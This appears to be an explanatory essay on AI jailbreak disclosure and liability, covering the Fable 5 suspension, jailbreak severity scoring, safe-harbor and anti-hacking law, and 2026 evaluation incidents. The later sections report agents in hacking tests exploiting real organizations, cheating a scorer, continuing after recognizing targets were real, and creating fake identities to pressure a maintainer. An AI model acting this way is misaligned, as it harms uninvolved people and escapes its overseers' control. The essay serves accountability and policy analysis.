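When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the fix seems to offer little protection against what Amazon demonstrated. The fix would be more useful if the technique could have drawn something more dangerous out of Fable 5, as the administration feared and Anthropic denied.

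### Amazon's interests

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also rents computing power to Anthropic and supplies it with chips. In *Investor and Informant*, aicentral points out that Amazon also sells access to competing AI models, none of which the order covered.

These interests conflict. A competitor might welcome the withdrawal of Fable 5, but an investor with billions at stake would not, especially shortly before a share listing. Amazon was also an early Glasswing partner, and because it hosts other companies' systems, it has good reason to fear a model that helps hackers. Its financial interests don't establish its motives, which it has declined to explain. One engineer told Fortune that some Amazon employees were joking that the company had "snitched".

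### Three routes of disclosure

People reported weaknesses in Fable 5 in three different ways within a few weeks.

Before the launch, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic said they found no universal jailbreak, but they found weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own report on the model, saying that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. That sounds at least as serious as what Amazon found. Anthropic described the jailbreak in a technical document and released the model, and nobody issued an order.

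Amazon's researchers disclosed their finding privately, reportedly to Anthropic first, and Jassy then spoke to the government. That sequence, which Anthropic confirms, led to the order. Amazon is also the only party in the story that fits Sacks's phrase "trusted partner".

The third route was public. Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with the model's supposed hidden instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. The company also said that getting a model to keep talking after it has refused does not disable the separate classifiers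 that guard against the worst uses.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Three weeks later, it was classifying minor jailbreaks that do neither. Pliny may well have had a jailbreak under this looser definition. That wouldn't establish whether the answers could help anyone do harm, which only Anthropic has reported checking.

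0DIN blames Pliny's posts for the order, but the accounts from Anthropic, Axios and Fortune all point to Amazon. The posts may have made officials more nervous, though no source has said so.

So the private report had a far more drastic result than the public posts, but that doesn't make private reporting a mistake. Amazon's discretion, while it lasted, kept the weakness from attackers. Moussouris later described the requests publicly, arguing that they were harmless, but Fable 5 was already offline, so no reader could try them on it.

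Anthropic has since opened another way to report hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, a program on HackerOne. The company also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. If that works, officials should hear about the next significant jailbreak from Anthropic, with an assessment, instead of from the head of another company.

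### How severe was it?

An assessment needs an agreed scale, and in June there was none. With its redeployment announcement, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring a jailbreak, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They can be applied to Amazon's finding, at least roughly:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
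| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | Several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Simple requests, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Confidential at first, but easy to stumble upon |

Mitchell (2026) reported on July 4, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that a fuller draft had followed within days. The draft's formula adds up the scores to rate a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the rating if the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

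Under this draft, capability gain matters more than the other three criteria. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

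So Amazon's finding gets CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were sound and covered everything the technique could do. If the technique could have helped with harder flaws, the other scores would count, and discoverability would be high because the draft treats an easily found technique as if it were public. The draft also lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a rating. Moussouris defended Fable 5 by claiming that the behavior couldn't be fixed, but under these rules that could have raised the rating.

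The rule about capability gain is sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities isn't much of a threat. But it also leads to the conclusion Anthropic had been defending in Washington, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency do it, by reproducing each jailbreak and trying it on models from several developers. CNAS's four criteria largely overlap with Anthropic's, but Anthropic has no separate score for depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic calls its framework an early draft and has invited criticism of it.

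### Sorting out the responsibility

Many people helped cause the shutdown. It probably wouldn't have happened that week without the researchers' finding, Jassy's conversations, Amodei's decision not to withdraw the model, and Lutnick's letter. The same is true of Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and its lack of any way to tell American users from foreign ones. The shutdown probably would have happened without Pliny. If the security agencies were about to get their export controls anyway, Amazon affected only the timing, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they were.

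Blame is easier to assign at the start and end of the chain of events than in the middle. The researchers tested a product, wrote down what they found and kept it private, which is close to what Dana should have done. It is hard to see what they did wrong, even if the finding turns out to be trivial.

Whether Jassy shares responsibility depends on what he told Bessent. Telling a government in confidence about a possible security risk doesn't violate the norms of coordinated disclosure, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would tell governments and developers at the same time. But somebody in his position should make clear how limited a finding is and what his own company stands to gain or lose. He behaved well if he told Bessent that his researchers had found a few known flaws and hadn't tested anything harder, but he shares the blame for the reaction if he let Bessent believe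 that Fable 5 was open to any hacker. No public account is detailed enough to show which he did.

Amodei's responsibility depends on what happened on Friday morning. If officials spent hours explaining their concern, he could have paused the model for a weekend while engineers looked into it, which would have disrupted users much less than the suspension did. If he got 90 minutes and no details, it's hard to blame him for arguing. Anthropic as a company seems to deserve little blame for the gap, because it warned at launch that some narrow jailbreaks would get through. It deserves somewhat more for releasing a model it had described as exceptionally dangerous before the government's review process was ready, although officials reportedly raised no objection at the time.

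On the public evidence, the government bears the most responsibility. It acted within about a day on a finding it hadn't explained to Anthropic, and it chose a measure that shut out allies and the company's own engineers. Evidence that a group linked to China was already using the bypass would change this judgment considerably, but officials have never published any.

Legal liability remains mostly hypothetical. Anthropic would have risked penalties if it had ignored the order, but the government may not have had the power to issue it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

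Anthropic was responsible for repairing the safeguard and did so in less than three weeks, with help from Amazon and the government. Only the government could lift the order. It also has the larger task of establishing a procedure for judging such reports, because there will be more of them. CNAS wants a standing process that would reproduce a reported jailbreak before anyone decides how to respond. In June, that could have started with a few engineers running Amazon's requests on Fable 5 and competing models.

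## What do terms of service and the law permit, and whom do they hold liable?

The dispute over Fable 5 involved a government and two large companies, all with lawyers, whereas Dana is a customer who accepted Halden's terms by clicking a button. Her legal trouble would probably start with those terms, because Halden can close her account the same evening without going to court.

### What the terms forbid

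The main developers restrict attempts to bypass their safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited bypassing the protective measures on its services, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking a model to get harmful answers without the company's permission. Google's terms of service prohibited jailbreaking outside its own safety and bug testing programs. xAI had a similar prohibition, with an exception for its official red team and anyone else it had approved.

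The same message may be allowed or forbidden depending on whether the company has agreed to it, and good intentions don't count as permission. Under Google's policy on prohibited uses, the company may make exceptions for educational or scientific work, but Google decides who gets one.

### Suspended accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had other reasons. They do describe one case, in which an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and a company may also ban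 the credit card and email address needed to open a new account.

Fear of losing access also affects what people study. Some researchers might choose milder attacks or share their results with only a few close contacts. Much of the testing has been on Meta's Llama models, partly because people can run them on their own machines and have no account to lose. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone the terms deterred from testing at all, so it may understate the problem.

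In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, Boucher describes losing his account after reporting a flaw he had found in a major image generator. It would produce nude images of people without their consent, against its maker's own rules. The company had no reporting program and no private contact for such problems, so he published his findings. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it, and the company suspended Boucher's account without explanation or appeal. A second journalist then found that the generator was still producing the images.

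Boucher doesn't name the company in his statement, and it may have a different version of events. If his account is right, the company acted against him faster than it addressed the flaw. He also decided not to open a second account to check whether the company had fixed it, because he thought this might break federal law.

### Two kinds of safe harbor

Halden can sue Dana, and it can lock her out. Longpre and colleagues propose a separate promise for each.

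Under the legal safe harbor, Halden would promise not to sue anyone who tests its chatbot in good faith and follows its published disclosure policy. It would treat the testing as authorized under anti-hacking law and waive any terms that forbid it. If somebody else sued the tester, Halden would make it known that the research was in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher can't rely much on a promise that the company may withdraw when it dislikes the results. Even a firm promise wouldn't protect her from prosecution, because a company can't waive the criminal law.

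Under the technical safe harbor, Halden would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and it would restore any it had suspended by mistake. It also couldn't turn down a project because the results might embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to run this. Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse under their access keys. Or Halden could keep suspending accounts that look suspicious but offer a prompt appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer.

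In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If a test exposed somebody's private data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Dana would not qualify, because she published her method the evening she found it. Under this proposal, Halden could still close her account and sue her.

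### Would attackers claim the same protection?

People who want to misuse a model would probably claim to be researchers, since some have already posed as testers to get a model's help. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection for researchers would depend on what people did, not on who they claimed to be. Someone who used Halden's chatbot for fraud could call himself a researcher, but he would have to show afterward that he had followed the rules. If he hadn't, Halden could still take action against him.

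This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor. Halden can do little to a foreign spy through legal action anyway, and a thief is unlikely to have promptly told Halden about the flaw he used.

Reviewing after the fact works less well for accounts, because if Halden leaves a suspicious account open for a month before reviewing it, an attacker can use it during that time. Halden can reduce that risk by suspending the account first and hearing appeals quickly, so that an honest researcher loses only a few days of work. Advance approval would be safer, but Dana has no university to vouch for her. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics.

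### What developers have adopted

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what this covered. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research, which protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

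The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further for a small group of testers. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers must have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. After release, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. Developers promise not to sue these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions much like those that Longpre and colleagues proposed. A developer can't delay publication for more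 than 30 business days after learning of a finding, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would make a serious risk materially worse.

This gives evaluators more freedom to publish than the biology bounties, whose NDAs let the company decide what can be published. But it protects only people who receive access as evaluators. If Dana lived in Lyon and tested Halden's chatbot through an ordinary account, the code would not protect her, even if Halden had signed it.

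### Anti-hacking law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids using a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and companies can sue, though a company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000. If breaking a website's terms were enough to violate the act, anyone who jailbroke a chatbot would risk prosecution or a lawsuit.

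The Supreme Court made that interpretation much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had broken his department's rules by taking money to look up a license plate in a database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason.

Dana was also entitled to use Halden's chatbot, so *Van Buren* helps her. It doesn't settle her case, because the court left open whether a contract can limit a person's access or only a technical barrier can. Halden could also argue that its safeguards were a technical barrier that she got past.

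In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as using a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety. Dana would have trouble meeting that definition because she wanted to embarrass Halden and posted wording that anyone could copy. But under the policy, prosecutors also should not bring a case just because somebody broke the terms of an ordinary public website, which would help her.

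The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also may not cover all AI testing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that checking a model for discrimination or inaccuracy is not necessarily "security" research, so existing protections may not apply. In 2024 the department said it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws.

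Another anti-hacking rule, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers asked for an exemption, and Boucher wrote his statement to support them. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the US Copyright Office, denied the request in October 2024.

The office reasoned that jailbreak prompts do not in themselves violate section 1201, and neither does opening a new account after a ban or getting around a limit on requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy celebrated this as a success for the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the clarification, but acknowledged that researchers still had no formal exemption. Breaking encryption to study a model's bias, for example, may still be illegal.

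So Boucher probably could have opened a second account without violating section 1201, although the company might still have sued him for breach of contract. Courts don't have to accept the office's interpretation. The office reviews exemptions every three years, and the next decision is due in 2027.

### When the test itself is a crime

A tester's purpose matters much less if the test produces a sexual image of a child. US federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess such images, including computer-generated ones that look real, and has no general exception for safety testing. Someone who gets an image generator to make one may commit a crime as soon as the image is generated, even with Halden's permission.

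Developers can look for warning signs in other ways, such as searching the training data for illegal images, but they can't safely test whether the model produces them. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing of illegal content.

In November 2025 the British government proposed such a protection in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images. The advantage is that somebody checks the testers before they start. Hobbyists would have no such permission, which makes sense for this material because the police would struggle to tell a self-appointed researcher from an offender, and the images can do harm whoever makes them.

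The US treats instructions for weapons differently. A 1999 federal law forbids teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the learner plans to use it for one. Dana's post alone is unlikely to meet that test, but she could have faced serious criminal charges if she had answered the reader who said he hated a neighbor and asked about an apartment building.

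### Suing the developer

The injured neighbor could sue Halden for negligence. He would have to show that Halden took too little care and that misuse of this kind was foreseeable. He could also sue under strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was careful.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn of its dangers. Raine was an ordinary user, not a tester, but OpenAI's defense also bears on testers because it relies partly on the company's terms of service.

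OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that Raine's misuse had caused or contributed to his death. OpenAI said that he had broken terms that prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, and cited a clause against treating the chatbot's answers as the only source of facts. It also denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

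The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The New York Times had reported that Raine got past some of ChatGPT's safeguards with a pretext the chatbot had suggested, which makes it hard for OpenAI to blame him for doing so.

The terms of service are the weakest part of OpenAI's defense. A rule against asking for advice about suicide is good evidence that the company expected some users to ask for it. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse relieves a company of responsibility only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. The argument about causation is more serious, but outsiders can't judge it well because the chat logs are sealed.

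No court is known to have ruled on the terms-of-service argument, and the rulings so far have been procedural. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a San Francisco judge had grouped 12 lawsuits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers said at a July 24 hearing that the number of lawsuits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.

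In April 2026 a federal judge also let a related case continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI wanted the case dismissed because the family was already suing in state court over the same events, but the judge decided that the claims were different enough for both suits to go ahead. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

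In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point to OpenAI's public rules for its models to show what the company could have done better. These rules prevent users from overriding the ban on reproducing copyrighted text but give less protection to the guidance on medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers argue in the complaint.

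This is a stronger argument for negligence than a single failure would be, because it relies on a precaution the company already used elsewhere. But OpenAI could reply that refusing every question about medication would also hurt people who need an answer. The company had not yet responded in court, but its spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it no longer offers.

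### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

The lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are closer to the neighbor's case, because the victims' injuries came from someone else's use of a chatbot. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes the suit that one victim's widow brought against OpenAI. She claims ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused shooter or was never properly designed to recognize the threat.

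OpenAI said it could not have known what the FSU shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 it also argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by November 25 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

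Whether OpenAI could have known depends on what the shooter typed and what its monitoring could detect. The argument about information is more general, and older cases support it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued a publisher after becoming gravely ill from wild mushrooms they had chosen using its guidebook. They lost because the court refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product.

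Unlike a book, a chatbot answers a particular person and can adjust its advice when he explains what went wrong. In May 2025 a different federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, but only to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury.

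If the argument about information succeeds, it will protect Dana at least as well as Halden. Her post is an ordinary publication, and American courts rarely hold writers liable for what their readers do. One exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the relatives of murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for hired killers. An appeals court let the case go ahead, but the publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it intended to help criminals, and Dana had no such intention.

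### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered a bill, the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), under which the developer of an advanced model would not be liable for "critical harms", the bill's term for catastrophes, if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could meet these requirements by agreeing to the EU's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

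The bill would not have helped Halden against the neighbor, because one injury is not a catastrophe. In a catastrophe, it would have protected a developer that was careless but not reckless. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that did not answer an email like the one Dana should have sent could have lost that protection. The bill would therefore have given companies another reason not to learn about weaknesses in their systems.

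Cutinello, reporting for The Daily Line, called the bill an OpenAI initiative. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, however, the company later said that its blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. That account is hard to reconcile with the bill's official summary, which begins with the shield.

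Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reported that this bill would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child serious harm. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. After the Senate extended the committee deadline several times, SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 and was still there in mid-June.

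Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. It is the first state law to require large AI developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Capitol Wolf reports that lawmakers amended the bill to clarify that it creates no civil liability. The neighbor therefore couldn't sue Halden for violating SB 315, though an audit that had found the weakness might help him prove negligence.

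### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles within the EU part of the argument that OpenAI is having in Florida. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member country must write it into its own law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

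Several of Halden's usual defenses would be much weaker. Its terms of service could not exclude liability to the injured person, and the stranger's part in causing the injury would not reduce what Halden owed. The directive's preamble applies this second rule even when someone exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. Halden could also be liable for a defect that it failed to fix with an update, because it controls the chatbot after release.

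A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Dana found this defect in an evening, so Halden would not meet that test by arguing that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that resists every jailbreak.

The neighbor's main difficulty would be the gas recipe. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to content such as the text of an e-book. Halden would argue that the recipe is also information. The neighbor could answer that the defect was in the safeguards, which are software. The neighbor's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the question.

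### Breach of contract, crime and wrongdoing

Breaking a company's terms of service is a matter between the user and the company. Whether an act is a crime depends on what the law prohibits, and whether it is wrong depends on whether the person had good reason for it. These often overlap, but an act can be a breach of terms, a crime or a wrong without being either of the others.

Suppose Halden hires a contractor named Priya to check whether its image generator will produce sexual images of children. Halden gives her written permission but doesn't ask a lawyer whether the test is legal. Priya reasonably assumes it did. The generator produces one image, and she deletes it and reports the weakness the same afternoon. She has done what her contract required, but she may have committed a serious crime under US law. It's much easier to blame Halden for requesting the test than to blame Priya,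 who ran it carefully and had good reason to think it was allowed.

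## Who is responsible when a test itself does damage?

Priya's test produced an illegal image, but the image never left Halden's systems. Suppose Halden next wants to know whether its newest model can break into computers. It switches off the filters that normally block this and gives the model a practice network to attack. The model gets onto the internet and breaks into a dental practice's server. The dentist, who has never used Halden's chatbot, pays a security firm $6,000 and spends two days telling patients that somebody may have seen their records.

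Dana and Halden could both point to the free choice of the stranger who copied Dana's post and made the gas. Halden can't do the same for the damage to the dentist's server, because the test caused it without any criminal's involvement. Halden also can't say that the dentist accepted the risk, because nobody asked her.

Halden gave the model the task of breaking into computers and chose the conditions, and the model can't be made to pay for the damage. Halden might reply that it never told the model to attack a dentist, which could reduce its blame if the attack was hard to foresee.

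### Testing safeguards and measuring capabilities

Dana, Mindgard, GAO and Amazon's researchers all tested whether a model would refuse, so its safeguards had to be on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests safeguards. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS.

A capability test measures what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Testers switch off the filters first, because otherwise they would be measuring the filters. Developers need the result to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

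The 2026 incidents described here all happened during tests of hacking skill, and they don't show that the safeguards on any public product failed. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal setup, it found that attacks on infrastructure could become over 100 times rarer. Both companies were judging their own products. "Switched off" is a slight exaggeration in Anthropic's case, since its models still had their safety training.

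Testers' duties to other people depend on whether they remove a model's safeguards. GAO's investigators left the chatbots' safeguards unchanged. Someone who removes a model's filters takes away a protection that other people depend on, and has to replace it by keeping the model contained.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models as agents on its own network when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates the break-in to July 11–13.

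The agents reached the internet on July 8. They then ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other services.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

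OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This rules out malice, but Hugging Face still had to clean up after a break-in.

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI, the company that caused it, and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to look into what its agents were doing, and on July 20 they connected the agents' activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

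### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. All of the break-ins involved a test environment run by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic had written in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but Claude did have access.

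- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
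- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began its search on Thursday, July 23, stopped its hacking tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and the three organizations on Monday. The two of the three it reached had not noticed anything.

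On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond their intended limits in tests by two outside partners, one of which was Irregular. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI says that a model exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the name of an invented target. Anthropic's first incident was so similar that Irregular may have given both companies the same exercise.

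Meta disclosed a breach at about the same time. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from all three developers compromised outside organizations while Irregular was testing them. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told BBC News Meta's case had exactly the same cause as Anthropic's. ITPro adds that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer, but that isn't evidence that a Google model broke into anything.

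### The British institute's runs

The *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, OpenAI's other partner, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

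Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in a total of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. We can't infer from these numbers how often either model would misbehave, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they did not escape. Its security staff noticed suspicious traffic on July 28 and ended every run within an hour. Before going public on August 4, AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted.

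### Who designed, controlled and could stop the tests

Responsibility for a test depends largely on who designed it, who controlled the network, and who could have stopped it. In the three best-documented cases, the answers are:

| Incident | Who set up the test | Who controlled the network | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Irregular and Anthropic | Irregular | Either, if it had been watching |
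| The British runs | AISI | AISI | AISI |

OpenAI alone is responsible for the tests on its own network, and it had warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, they found that an internal service had been taken over. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

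OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is a reasonable excuse for May, when the behavior was new, but a poor one for restarting the tests two days after finding that an internal service had been compromised. The agents got out again through a flaw nobody had known about, but after those weeks somebody should have expected them to look for one. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the messages at the time. That may excuse those leaders, but the company was responsible for making sure they heard about such things.

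AISI also set up its test, controlled the network and could stop it. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In its favor, AISI stopped the runs quickly once it noticed the problem, has no product to sell, and runs these tests to protect the public. But the maintainer who had to deal with many invented people never volunteered to help with the test.

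Anthropic and OpenAI share some responsibility for AISI's incident because they trained the models and let AISI run them without filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the willingness of the company's models to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A developer can warn testers about such tendencies, even though it can't prevent every mistake in their tests. Anthropic says it had described this tendency in earlier safety reports, so AISI had some reason to expect trouble, even if it didn't expect fake identities.

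### "The contractor misconfigured it"

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all attributed the breaches at Irregular to a misconfiguration. Irregular deserves much of the blame because it ran the environment, developers hired it for its expertise, and the same kind of fault affected three clients. Irregular told Semafor that this wasn't a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The company presumably meant to reassure people, but the statement makes its position worse, because it would be easier to forgive a contractor whose defenses had failed against a sophisticated attack.

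Anthropic also calls the cause a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which suggests that neither had checked what the other was doing. Anthropic told its model that there was no internet access but hadn't checked. It could also have found the problem much earlier, because once it searched the records, it needed only two days to find break-ins that went back to April.

Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on the defense. It lists checks that both companies could have made and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude to repairs, but it doesn't mean Anthropic accepts all the blame.

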